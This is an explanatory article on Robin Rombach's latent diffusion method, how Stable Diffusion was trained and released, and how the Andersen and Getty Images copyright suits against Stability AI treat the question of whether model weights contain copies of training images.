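# Robin Rombach's latent diffusion work in the copyright suits against Stability AI

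## How latent diffusion works and how Stable Diffusion came to be released

Robin Rombach is a computer scientist who co-invented latent diffusion, a method for generating images from written descriptions. He and Patrick Esser, a researcher at Runway, led the first release of Stable Diffusion, the image generator that made the method available to the public in August 2022. The English company Stability AI supplied the computing power. Two copyright suits followed. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a group of artists is suing in a federal court in San Francisco; Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024) lists ten of them. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the picture agency sued in the High Court in London, which gave judgment on 4 November 2025.

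Both courts have had to understand the method because the claims depend on what training does with a picture. Training such a model requires copying pictures, but the public then downloads a file of numbers. Both suits raise the question of whether that file can legally count as a copy of the pictures.

Rombach is not a defendant in either case. Getty sued one company, Stability AI Limited, according to the title page of the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated [Proposed] Order Entering Deposition Protocol* (2025) lists the defendants in the American case as two Stability companies, the online art community DeviantArt, the image-generation company Midjourney, and Runway.

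### The method

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove random noise from images. Engineers add noise to pictures and train the network to predict the added noise. A network that does this well can start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new picture.

Earlier models of this kind usually worked directly on pixels, which took a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, put the training time for the most powerful ones at 150 to 1,000 days on a single data-centre graphics processor. Much of that computation was wasted, because most of the bits in a digital picture encode detail too fine for people to notice, and a pixel-based model has to process all of them.

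To address this, Rombach and colleagues split the job in two. They first trained an autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ turns an image $x$ into a smaller array of numbers, the latent $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$. The decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the latent back into an image, $\mathcal{D}(z)$, that looks almost the same as the original. They tried shrinking the image's height and width by factors from 1 (no shrinking) to 32. Stable Diffusion uses a factor of 8.

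The arithmetic for one picture goes as follows. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has three colour values for each pixel, so it consists of 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers. Its latent has 64 rows and 64 columns with four values at each position, or 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers. That is 48 times fewer. (The saving in storage is smaller, since a latent value normally takes up more than the single byte that holds a colour value.)

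This first stage compresses images in the ordinary sense, one at a time. The artists in *Andersen* make the much larger claim that the whole method is compression. The decoder can rebuild a photograph from its latent, but it has to be given that latent, and the files that Stable Diffusion users download do not include a store of latents made from the training images.

The second stage is the diffusion model proper, which works entirely on latents. One step of training begins with an image and its caption. The encoder produces the latent $z$. The training program picks a noise level $t$ at random, draws an array of random numbers $\epsilon$ of the same shape as the latent, and mixes the two:

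$$z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

As $t$ rises, $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows, so that at the highest levels almost nothing of the picture remains. The network, written $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy latent, the noise level and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The program then adjusts the network's weights slightly so as to reduce this quantity, the loss:

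$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \hat{\epsilon} \rVert^2\big], \qquad \text{where } \hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y))$$

The formula subtracts the noise the network predicted from the noise the program added, squares the differences and adds them up. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average of that sum over the training images with their captions $y$, random draws of noise and noise levels. Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the picture, because anyone who knows $z_t$ and the noise can solve the mixing equation for $z$.

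The remaining symbol, $\tau_\theta(y)$, stands for the caption after a text encoder has turned it into a list of vectors. These reach the image network through a mechanism known as cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

Here $Q$ comes from the noisy latent, while $K$ and $V$ come from the text. The network scores how well each position in the latent matches each piece of the caption, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and blends in information from the text in those proportions. Rombach and colleagues trained the text encoder and the image network together. The developers of Stable Diffusion v1.x instead used OpenAI's pretrained CLIP text encoder and left it unchanged.

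To generate a picture, the user types a prompt and the program fills a latent with random numbers. The network estimates the noise in the latent, using the prompt as a guide, and the program removes part of that noise. This cycle repeats many times, and the decoder then converts the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. Different starting numbers produce a different picture for the same prompt. The training images influence the result through the model's weights, but the program does not use the images themselves at this stage.

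### From a photograph on the web to a generated image

The suits concern five different things, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to follow one photograph from a picture agency's website.

LAION, a non-profit organisation registered in Hamburg, announced LAION-5B on 31 March 2022. The dataset holds 5.85 billion pairs, each made up of a web address that points to an image and the caption that the website's owner attached to it, but not the images themselves. According to the High Court of Justice, LAION built the dataset's smaller predecessor, LAION-400M, by filtering Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for images with captions and using CLIP to select the pairs. It apparently made LAION-5B in a similar way, with further filters. All versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on subsets of LAION-5B that together hold about 3 billion pairs. A stock photographer is suing over LAION-5B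 in Germany, where the Federal Court of Justice is due to rule on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

Training on linked images requires downloading them first, a step engineers call materialisation. By Stability's account in the London case, the training process downloaded each image and stored a copy with Amazon's cloud storage service. These downloaded images, which are literal copies, are the second thing at issue.

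Training then makes further copies. The program briefly loads each stored image into the memory of the graphics processors. Stability accepts that "at least some" pictures from Getty's websites went through this process, and has agreed not to contest that seventeen specific works did, for v1.4, v2.0 and the later SD XL models. It has always maintained that the servers were outside the United Kingdom, and Getty later acknowledged that it had no evidence of training inside the country.

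The fourth thing is the weights, which start as random values. Each training step changes them a little in the direction that lowers the loss. When training ends, the developers have a file of numbers that determines how the network responds to any input. Users can download that file and run the model on their own computers. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who tried the Getty case, wrote in her introduction to the technology that "the model itself does not store training data". She did not have to decide this as a contested fact, because Getty did not argue that the weights contain copies of its images.

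Finally, the model generates pictures for its users, called outputs. Most do not closely resemble any single training image, but some might. Memorisation, in which a model retains a particular training image closely enough to produce a near-identical one, would explain any that do.

The loss formula shows how memorisation could arise. When a latent is nearly all noise, the network has little information except the caption. The prediction with the lowest average error then corresponds to a blend of all the training images that fit the caption. For "a dog on a beach", the blend covers many different pictures, and later steps settle on one of many possible dogs as the noise decreases. But if the training set pairs one unusual caption with the same photograph hundreds of times, the blend is close to that photograph, and the network lowers its error by fitting it. The formula allows this outcome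 but does not make it the usual one. How often it happens depends on the data and the size of the network, and can only be measured by experiment.

Stability accepts that people can use Stable Diffusion to make images with Getty's watermark. Getty puts that mark on every picture it displays online, so a model can learn it from many photographs without retaining any one of them.

### The release of Stable Diffusion

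Rombach studied physics at Heidelberg from 2013 to 2020 and then began a doctorate there under Björn Ommer, whose computer vision group, CompVis, moved to LMU Munich in 2021, according to SIGGRAPH Asia's *Robin Rombach*. The group published the latent diffusion paper on 20 December 2021 and put code and trained weights on GitHub a day later. That first model was trained on LAION-400M, and both sides in the London case agreed that Stability was not responsible for it. Stability's technical expert, Thomas Brox, gave unchallenged evidence that the paper and the CompVis code supplied the "underlying model architecture" of the first Stable Diffusion.

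CompVis lacked computing power. Under an agreement between Rombach and Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder and chief executive, Stability gave Rombach and another CompVis researcher access to a cluster of Amazon servers. CompVis later thanked the company for "a generous compute donation". At trial, the parties disputed how far Stability's role went beyond providing computing power. In messages from May and June 2022, Stability staff discussed the training and development of the model with Rombach, Esser and the CompVis team.

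On 10 August 2022 Stability announced a first release to researchers and wrote that Esser and Rombach had led the work. The public release came on or around 22 August. CompVis posted four versions, v1.1 to v1.4, with the code on its GitHub page and the weights on its page at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The licence named "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors" as the copyright owners. It allowed commercial use but banned certain harmful uses. A few weeks earlier, Mostaque had told colleagues in a chat that Esser and Rombach wanted to use the Apache licence, a standard open-source licence with no such restrictions.

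At the same time, Stability offered v1.4 through DreamStudio, a paid web service that ran the model on the company's system, so users did not need to download anything. By mid-October, Mostaque was claiming more than 1.5 million DreamStudio users, and Stability counted over 200,000 downloads of the open version.

The difference between the two routes mattered in the London case, where Getty argued that downloading the model in the UK amounted to importing it. Users could download v1.x only from the hosting sites, and the High Court found that Stability was not directly liable for what CompVis had released on its pages on those sites. Rombach did not work for Stability at the time. He joined as head of research in the autumn of 2022 and remained in Germany.

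Stability released v2.0 on 24 November 2022, this time on its own GitHub and Hugging Face pages and under a licence that named the company as a copyright owner. The developers had trained v2.0 from scratch instead of starting from the v1.x weights, and had used a new dataset and a different text encoder. Evidence of what v1.x can reproduce therefore does not necessarily apply to v2.0, or vice versa. Getty issued its claim on 16 January 2023 and later extended it to the SD XL models that Stability released that year.

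Rombach later left Stability and founded the image-model company Black Forest Labs with Esser and Andreas Blattmann, his co-author on the latent diffusion paper. The three discuss the move in a16z's *The Researcher to Founder Journey, and the Power of Open Models* (2024).

His public remarks about Stable Diffusion have mostly been about openness. In Stability's announcement of 10 August 2022, he and Esser looked forward to what would come out of "open, collaborative research efforts". As chief executive, he gave a speech to G7 leaders, printed in Black Forest Labs' *Our co-founder and CEO urges G7 leaders to back open innovation* (2026). He counted Stable Diffusion among the models his team had co-developed and argued for releasing such technology openly. He conceded that people can misuse open models and that these models are hard to withdraw after release. He did not mention training data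 or either lawsuit in the speech.

*Training Data Disclosure* (2026), which a California law requires Rombach's company, Black Forest Labs, to publish, covers only the company's own FLUX models. It lists data acquired privately from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, usage data and synthetic data. The company says it began collecting data in about 2024, so the disclosure does not show how Stable Diffusion was trained. On 20 October 2026 the music company Poseidon Wave Media filed a copyright suit over FLUX against Black Forest Labs' American arm in Brooklyn. It alleges that the company trained its video models on copies of 236 recordings and songs ripped from streaming services (PayAuthors, *Music company Poseidon Wave Media sues Black Forest Labs*, 2026).

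## Andersen v. Stability AI: what the artists allege and what the judge has allowed

Judge William Orrick has ruled twice on the artists' claims in *Andersen*, both times on motions to dismiss, in which defendants argue that a claim must fail even if the facts alleged are true. At this stage the judge takes the artists' factual allegations as true, though he need not accept bare conclusions. He draws reasonable inferences in the artists' favour and asks whether they have a plausible claim. He hears no witnesses and does not decide whose account is right. The artists must still prove any claim that survives, and neither ruling is evidence of what Stable Diffusion's weights contain.

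### The parties

Three artists filed the suit on 13 January 2023: Sarah Andersen, who draws the comic strip *Sarah's Scribbles*, the painter Kelly McKernan, and Karla Ortiz, an illustrator who works on films and video games. Seven more joined them that November: Gerald Brom, Adam Ellis, Julia Kaye, Gregory Manchess, Grzegorz Rutkowski, Hawke Southworth and Jingna Zhang. The ten hope to represent everyone in the United States who owns copyright in an image used to train the defendants' products. They found their pictures in the LAION datasets by searching their names on two sites. American law generally requires copyright registration before an infringement suit, and six of the artists had registered copyrights in works they found in LAION-5B.

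Judge Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarised the four companies' different links to Stable Diffusion in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024). The artists allege that Stability trained v2.0 and SD XL and released them for free, and that Runway did the same with v1.5. They allege that Midjourney trained its own models on LAION-400M and LAION-5B and built Stable Diffusion into its product. They concede that DeviantArt trained no models. It put v1.4, the CompVis model, into a paid image generator called DreamUp.

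The artists' filings describe Rombach as a Stability employee and Esser as a Runway employee. Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) calls each of them "a principal developer of the technology underlying Stable Diffusion".

### The model as a store of copies

The artists first described the technology in Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), which draws on three research papers. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's team introduced diffusion in 2015. According to the artists, the program adds noise to a picture in steps, records how each step changes it, and can then reverse the steps to recover the picture. The model supposedly stores such a sequence for every training image. They credit a 2020 paper by Jonathan Ho's team at Berkeley with ways to store the pictures more compactly, as "latent images", and to blend two of them into a new one.

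The artists next allege that Rombach's key improvement in the latent diffusion paper was to let a text prompt select stored latent images by their captions. By their account, a prompt for a dog in a baseball cap eating ice cream would pick out latent images with those labels and merge them. They compare the model to a directory of billions of JPEG files and call it "a 21st-century collage tool". They conclude that every output is a derivative work, a new work adapted from existing ones.

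The artists' allegations partly match how the method works. Training copies the pictures, and a latent is a compressed version of a picture. The network is also trained to predict each training image correctly, so the artists have some basis for saying that the model is meant to reconstruct images.

The artists' account of storage does not match the method. The training program keeps no record of the noise for each picture, and the file that users download contains no latents that a prompt could select. Ho's blending example is not evidence of storage, because the researchers gave the program both photographs, while someone who types a prompt supplies none.

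These errors do not decide the case, because a network can memorise a picture without storing it as a separate file. If a user could regenerate one of Andersen's cartoons from the weights, the artists would be right about that cartoon even though they had the mechanism wrong. But they conceded in their first complaint that, in general, no output was "likely to be a close match" for any specific training image, and the defendants have relied heavily on that sentence.

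The artists also quoted Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive. Their first complaint cited his August 2022 remark about compressing "the knowledge of over 100 terabytes of images". In the amended complaint, Joseph Saveri Law Firm used a stronger remark from a September 2022 podcast, in which Mostaque said that Stability and its collaborators had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that "can recreate any of those".

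Both remarks refer to the same amount of data, but they make different claims. A model could compress "knowledge" of pictures by learning what dogs generally look like, but to recreate any of the pictures, it would have to store all of them at a compression of 50,000 to one. The podcast remark is weak evidence that it did, because it is an executive's description of his product rather than a measurement. On a motion to dismiss, though, the judge had to read it in the artists' favour.

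### The first order, 30 October 2023

Judge Orrick of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed most of the original complaint in his *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2023), but let the artists amend most of the dismissed claims. McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims because they had not registered their works. Andersen could sue only over the sixteen collections she had registered.

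The judge allowed Andersen's direct infringement claim against Stability to proceed. She alleged that the company had acquired billions of images without permission and trained Stable Diffusion on them. Stability denied this but accepted that the judge could not yet decide who was right. The defendants also wanted Andersen to list each work they had allegedly copied, but the judge found her search results sufficient given the size of the dataset.

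DeviantArt and Midjourney fared better. The artists had not alleged specific facts showing that either company had collected or trained on their pictures, so the claims against them depended largely on what Stable Diffusion contained. The defendants argued that nobody could compress five billion images into a working program, and that the artists' own account of diffusion described equations capturing concepts rather than storing copies.

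The judge found it unclear what the complaint meant by "compressed copies" and told the artists to define the term. Whether they meant that the program contains copies of the pictures or mathematical instructions that can rebuild them in whole or in part, they had to supply supporting facts. He also found it implausible that every output was a derivative work, since not every training image was under copyright, and he doubted that the claim could succeed without some similarity between the output and the original.

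At the hearing, the two sides disagreed about how much the public code could reveal. According to the judge, Stability replied that only the "weight files" might not be public, and that these were irrelevant to whether the model contained compressed copies. That is hard to reconcile with how the method works, because if Stable Diffusion holds a copy of a training picture, the copy is in the weights. CompVis had also already published the v1.x weights online.

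### The second order, 12 August 2024

The artists filed an amended complaint that added Runway as a defendant and described the model at greater length. Judge Orrick allowed all the copyright claims to proceed.

| Claim | Defendants | Outcome in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement by training | Stability, Runway, Midjourney | Went forward; Stability and Runway had not challenged it |
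| Direct infringement through the model itself | All four | Went forward |
| Induced infringement | Stability, Runway | Went forward |
| Removing or falsifying copyright information | Stability, Runway, Midjourney | Failed for good |
| Unjust enrichment | All four | Failed, with one more chance to amend |
| False endorsement and trade dress | Midjourney | Went forward |
| Breach of contract | DeviantArt | Failed for good |

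The second row of the table covers two theories. Under the model theory, the trained model is an infringing copy of the artists' works or a derivative work. Under the distribution theory, giving people the model amounts to distributing the works. The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object from which people can perceive or reproduce a work, directly or with the help of a machine, so a file of numbers can be a copy if it contains the work.

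Judge Orrick wrote that both theories depend on whether the artists' works are "contained, in some manner, in Stable Diffusion as distributed and operated". He reasoned that it would not matter at this stage if the works were present only as mathematical representations, just as a film remains a film on videotape or disc.

Runway replied that the artists had misread the research and had not identified any output substantially similar to their works. Runway and the other defendants also asked why the artists could not show where the copies were in the open-source code. The artists answered that some components, including weights files, were not open to everyone, and the judge accepted this.

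DeviantArt relied on a study the artists had cited, in which Nicholas Carlini's team tested 350,000 of the most duplicated training images on v1.4 and found only 109 near-copies. DeviantArt also warned that a ruling against it would make millions of people who had downloaded such models infringers. The judge would not dismiss the claim based on the study, because the artists disputed what its sample and results implied.

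Judge Orrick's ruling on DeviantArt is the clearest test of the model theory. Runway had not challenged the training claim, so the direct infringement claims against it would have gone ahead anyway, and the judge noted that he did not need to address the other theories. DeviantArt had not trained any model, so the claim against it could survive only if the model it had copied might contain the artists' works. He held that the artists had plausibly alleged this. He did not separately decide whether a model can be a derivative work. Judge Vince Chhabria had rejected that idea in 2023 for Meta's language models, but Judge Orrick considered image generators materially different.

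The judge left what is inside the model to summary judgment because it is a question of fact. In 2024 he had only the two sides' opposing readings of the same papers and remarks. At summary judgment, a judge examines testimony, documents and expert reports, and can decide a claim without a trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter.

The claim of induced infringement concerns what other people do with the model. Stability AI's *Notice of Motion and Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' First Amended Complaint* (2024) argues that if the claim means users infringe simply by copying the model, it repeats the direct infringement claim, and if it means Stability encourages users to make infringing pictures, the artists have no facts to support it.

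Stability's lawyers also relied on the Supreme Court's 1984 ruling on video recorders, which protects sellers of products with substantial lawful uses. Judge Orrick thought this case was different because the artists allege that Stable Diffusion necessarily draws on copies of protected works whenever it runs. He left for later the question of whether its ability to reproduce training images was "a glitch", as Stability contends, or deliberate.

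The law on this point may since have shifted towards the companies. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement, and Midjourney has invoked that decision in a separate suit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. The studios reply that the decision does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

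The claims about copyright information relied on a statute that forbids removing details such as an artist's signature from a work. Judge Orrick agreed with other judges in California that the relevant provision requires an identical copy, and the artists had not alleged that Stable Diffusion could produce one of any of their works. The lack of that allegation did not defeat the model theory, because a model might contain a recognisable version of a picture without reproducing it exactly.

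Midjourney also faces claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. Its chief executive posted a list of about 4,700 artists whose styles the product could produce, and five of the plaintiffs were on it.

### Discovery and the schedule

The artists filed a further amended complaint on 31 October 2024, according to The Fashion Law's *Andersen, et al., v. Stability AI Ltd., et al*. In 2025 the parties drew up a protocol for depositions, in which witnesses answer questions under oath. They have also been working on contention interrogatories, written questions that require a party to explain the basis of its claims or defences. On 6 October 2026 the judge refused a joint request for more time on these. Expert evidence matters most to the model theory, and the experts' opening reports are due on 8 December 2026.

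The judge has postponed the summary judgment hearing twice this year. In February he moved it from 4 November 2026 to 17 February 2027, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits. On 28 September he granted the artists another extension over Stability's opposition. The hearing is now set for 29 September 2027 (PayAuthors, *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing*, 2026), and will also cover whether the artists can represent a class. Expert discovery closes on 12 April 2027, and motions are due on 17 June. The judge has not set a trial date, and he wrote that he did "not expect to grant any further continuances". The remaining claims are for copyright infringement against all four companies and Lanham Act violations against Midjourney.

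### Fair use and the related suits

Even if the artists prove copying, the companies can argue fair use, a defence that permits some copying without a licence. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. DeviantArt raised the defence in 2024, and Judge Orrick said it needed evidence. In June 2025 two other judges in his district ruled on language models trained on books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria granted Meta partial summary judgment on fair use, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria grants extension to schedule in Kadrey v Meta* (2025). He found that the authors had offered too little evidence of market harm, but warned that such copying would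 often be illegal. Neither decision binds Judge Orrick, and in neither case had the authors shown that the model gave users substantial copies of their books. On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected fair use for ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on Westlaw's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Rightsholders are still contesting the 2025 rulings. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents them, argued in a brief against OpenAI that training is not transformative and that a market for training licences already exists.

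Getty is also suing Stability in the United States. It first sued in 2023 in Delaware, where Stability disputed the court's jurisdiction, and filed again in the Northern District of California in August 2025. According to Knowing Machines, a research project on AI training data, Getty originally alleged that Stability had trained Stable Diffusion on more than 12 million Getty photographs, and that the model produced pictures with a distorted version of Getty's watermark, which could mislead people about their source. Most of Getty's claims survived a motion to dismiss in April 2026, and the trial is due in January 2028.

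In another suit, the car-photography company Evox Productions alleges that Stability, Runway and DeviantArt used about 104,000 of its pictures without permission, and on 12 October 2026 the three asked the court to dismiss its claims (PayAuthors, *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, 2026).

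## Getty Images v. Stability AI: the UK trial, the ruling and the appeal

While the parties in *Andersen* are still gathering evidence, the London case has gone to trial. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith heard nineteen witnesses of fact and two technical experts over twelve days in June 2025, and had access to Stability's internal emails and chat messages. In 2023 she had refused to dismiss two of Getty's copyright claims before trial because she wanted full legal argument and findings of fact first.

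Getty accused Stability of copying millions of pictures. Getty estimated that more than 50,000 photographers and other contributors had licensed work to it exclusively. To keep the trial manageable, the parties agreed that the judge would decide questions of ownership on 28 sample works.

### The claims Getty dropped

Shortly before closing submissions, Getty dropped three claims. The first was that Stability had infringed copyright by copying Getty's pictures during training. That claim depended on copying inside the United Kingdom, and Getty had no evidence that anyone had trained Stable Diffusion there. The second was that some generated images infringed copyright. Stability had since blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples, which gave Getty most of what it could have won in court on that claim. The third, for infringement of database rights, depended on the other two, so Getty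 dropped it as well.

The judge therefore did not rule on whether developers may train on copyright pictures without permission. She also made no finding about where the training took place, because Stability had not asked for one. In December 2025 she dismissed the abandoned claims. In her ruling, the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), she required the court order to record that Getty had pursued the claims as far as closing submissions and then dropped them. She wanted to stop anyone, in Britain or abroad, from later suggesting that the court had "actually adjudicated" on them.

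Getty still had its claims about watermarks and a claim of secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in infringing copies rather than make them. Training abroad does not automatically defeat such a claim, because the test is whether making the imported article in the UK would have infringed copyright.

### Who released the first version

Getty accepted that it could not win its secondary copyright claim over v1.1 to v1.4 unless Stability had itself made them available on the CompVis pages. Almost all the evidence on this point came from documents.

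Getty relied on what Emad Mostaque, Stability's chief executive, wrote about the model before its release, arguing that this was how a company writes about its own product. In June 2022 he sought support from a firm called Chaotic Capital for "our cutting edge open image model". A week later he told Amazon that the CompVis team was "part of team stability now". In July he told colleagues that they would release the model on both the CompVis and Stability GitHub pages.

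The judge thought that collaborators would write in the same way. On 8 August, Christoph Schuhmann of LAION asked whether they would announce Stable Diffusion as a "cooperative Stability-EAI-LAION-Compvis effort", and Mostaque did not object. (EAI is EleutherAI, a research community that supported the project.) In the same chat, Apolinário Passos, apparently an engineer at Hugging Face, suggested giving the academic model a different name from Stability's service because he worried that people would blame the service for images made with the unfiltered model. The judge inferred that Passos regarded the model as a CompVis product.

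The public documents supported Stability's case more directly. Its announcement of 10 August 2022, which credited Esser and Rombach, and its announcement of 22 August both linked to the CompVis pages. The Stability GitHub page that Mostaque had mentioned was not yet in place. The v1.x licence named Rombach, Esser and contributors, not Stability, as the copyright owners. The High Court of Justice held that by posting the links, Stability had only told people where to find the model.

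This finding covers only Stability's direct liability, because Getty had expressly said that it was not alleging joint liability with CompVis. Under a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed*, paying for or procuring someone else's infringement does not make a company directly liable for it. The judge did not decide whether Stability could have shared liability with CompVis, or whether Rombach or CompVis had infringed anyone's copyright.

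Stability dropped Richard Vencu, a former employee, as a witness the day before he was due to testify. He had taken part in several of the chats, and the judge accepted that he might have known something useful about the release. But she would not use his absence to infer a fact that the documents contradicted.

The secondary copyright claim therefore continued only against later models. Stability accepted that it had released v2.x and SD XL.

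### What the experts agreed

Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, gave expert evidence for Getty, and Thomas Brox of the University of Freiburg gave it for Stability. By the end of the trial, they had no substantive disagreement on the remaining issues. They agreed that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values associated with billions of training images". In unchallenged evidence, Brox added that the model learns statistical patterns associated with the words in captions, and that the weights file is far too small to hold the whole training set.

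At the judge's request, the experts also wrote a joint primer on the technology, which explains why most training pictures individually have little lasting effect on the model. The training program processes images in small batches and combines the weight changes computed for each image in a batch. One picture may raise a weight while another lowers it. Where many pictures share a pattern, their effects add up and the network learns it. The program normally returns to a given picture only after it has gone through the whole dataset.

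Duplicate images or too many passes through the dataset can prevent this averaging. The risk of memorisation is greatest for unusual pictures, which the network cannot easily represent together with others. It may use some of its weights to memorise such a picture and the rest for general patterns. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images that are nearly identical to training images, and others that derive from a training image in whole or in part.

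Their evidence qualifies the judge's introductory statement that the model "does not store training data". But the judge found no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's works or produced an image derived from one. Getty did not try to prove memorisation at trial, and argued that it could win even if the weights contained no copies.

### Whether a downloaded file is an "article"

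That argument depended on a few provisions of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988:

| Section | Effect |
|---|---|
| 17 | Copying includes storing a work electronically in any medium, even briefly |
| 22 | Bars importing an infringing copy, except for private and domestic use |
| 23 | Bars possessing an infringing copy in the course of business, and selling or distributing one |
| 27(2) | Treats an article as an infringing copy if making it infringed copyright |
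| 27(3) | Extends this to imported articles if making them in the UK would have infringed copyright |

Sections 22 and 23 apply only to an "article", and only if the defendant knew or had reason to believe that it was an infringing copy. Getty argued that the weights were an article and that users imported them by downloading them. Training involves storing copies of pictures, so it would have infringed copyright if it had taken place in Britain. Getty read section 27(3) to mean that this was enough to make the weights an infringing copy.

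Stability first argued that an "article" has to be a physical object. It cited a legal dictionary whose examples all concerned physical things, and said that nobody can import or possess pure information. Getty pointed out that people speak of newspaper articles and that copies can be electronic.

The judge sided with Getty. The Act does not define "article", but sections 22 and 23 refer to an article that *is* an infringing copy, so she looked at what can count as a copy. Section 17 covers electronic storage in "any medium". In 1988 that meant floppy disks and magnetic tape, but British courts generally interpret statutes in light of later technology, and she held that the section now covers cloud storage too. The EU's Court of Justice had also held that saving a work to the cloud reproduces it.

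She described cloud storage as having "no physical instantiation", which is imprecise, since the data is stored on disks in a data centre. Her other reason does not depend on that description. If only physical objects counted, these sections would not protect copyright owners against someone who sends an infringing electronic copy into the country over the internet.

Stability also wanted the judge to read what ministers and other members said in Parliament's debates on the Act. She declined because courts consult such debates only when a statute is ambiguous, obscure or leads to absurdity, and she found that none of these applied.

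### Whether an infringing copy must contain a copy

Stability's second defence succeeded. It argued that an infringing copy, physical or not, must at some point have been a copy of the work.

Both sides relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about a memory chip that held a copy of one of Sony's works for a fraction of a second. Mr Justice Laddie held that the chip was an infringing copy during that time. Getty emphasised his remark that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made", and that it need not remain a copy afterwards. Getty argued that the weights were infringing from the moment training finished, because the training program had copied the pictures to make the weights.

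Mrs Justice Joanna Smith read the case differently. The chip had briefly held a complete copy, and it stopped being an infringing copy when the data disappeared. Stability argued only that an article must have contained a copy at some point, not that it must keep one. The weights never contained a copy. The servers stored the pictures and the graphics processors loaded them into memory, but the weights only changed in response. The judge called them "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

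The wording of section 27 gives Getty some support, because it defines an infringing copy by how the article is made and does not mention what it contains. The judge answered that Parliament had chosen the term "infringing copy", and that the words of a defined term help to explain its definition. She drew this principle from a 2018 pensions case, *G4S v G4S Trustees*. She held that an infringing copy must therefore be a copy in the sense explained in section 17.

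Getty's reading could also apply very broadly. If a historian unlawfully photocopied a hundred journal articles while researching a book but reproduced none of them in it, it would be odd to call the book an infringing copy of the articles. Getty could reply that the photocopying was only preparation for the book, while in training the copying is part of the process that produces the weights. The judge answered that kind of argument by separating working out information from recording it. For an intangible article, she held, the relevant "making" is the production of the record, here the file of weights. Producing that file does not reproduce a picture unless the weights contain one.

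The judge's response on the purpose of the Act is less persuasive. Lindsay Lane, Getty's barrister, warned that companies could infringe copyright abroad and then bring the results into Britain. The judge replied that Parliament could not have meant to cover a model that is not an infringing copy. But whether the model is an infringing copy was the point in dispute, so this reply adds nothing unless the judge's other arguments are right.

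Even if they are, another claimant could win on different facts. If someone proved that a model's weights contain a copy of a particular photograph, those weights could be an infringing copy, and the claimant could rely on the judge's ruling that an article need not be physical.

### Importation and the trade mark findings

In case her interpretation of the law was wrong, the judge also made findings of fact. She found that people in the UK had downloaded v2.x and SD XL many times, "perhaps running into millions", and that these downloads counted as importation. It did not matter for section 27(3) whether Stability or the user was the importer. She also found that Stability had distributed these models in the course of business through Hugging Face.

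Getty accepted that using DreamStudio did not import the model into the UK, because the service's servers were abroad and users never received the model. Taylor Wessing (2025) noted that even if Getty had won, Stability and other developers would still have been free to offer web-based versions to British users.

Getty won part of its trade mark claim because early versions of Stable Diffusion had shown UK users images with Getty's watermarks, but the judge called the infringement "historic and extremely limited", according to Shepherd and Wedderburn. She found no real-world evidence that UK users had seen the watermarks in images from later models, and rejected Stability's argument that users were responsible for the watermarks, according to A&O Shearman's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*.

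### The appeal

On 16 December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement and refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. She considered the meaning of "infringing copy" a pure question of law on which reasonable lawyers could disagree. No court had previously applied the phrase to an AI model, and she accepted that the answer could affect software more generally. She allowed Getty to argue all its grounds, without saying that each had a real prospect of success.

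Getty argues on appeal that an infringing copy does not have to be an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*). At trial, Stability called that interpretation "exorbitant" because the weights had never contained the pictures and the training had taken place in the United States.

*Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat, questions whether the issue is purely one of law, since the judge's conclusion also rested on complicated findings of fact and on Getty's concessions. How much those matter depends on how "infringing copy" is interpreted. Getty argues that making a model can be enough, which would make the contents of the weights irrelevant. But if an infringing copy must have contained a copy, Getty's concession about the weights defeats its claim.

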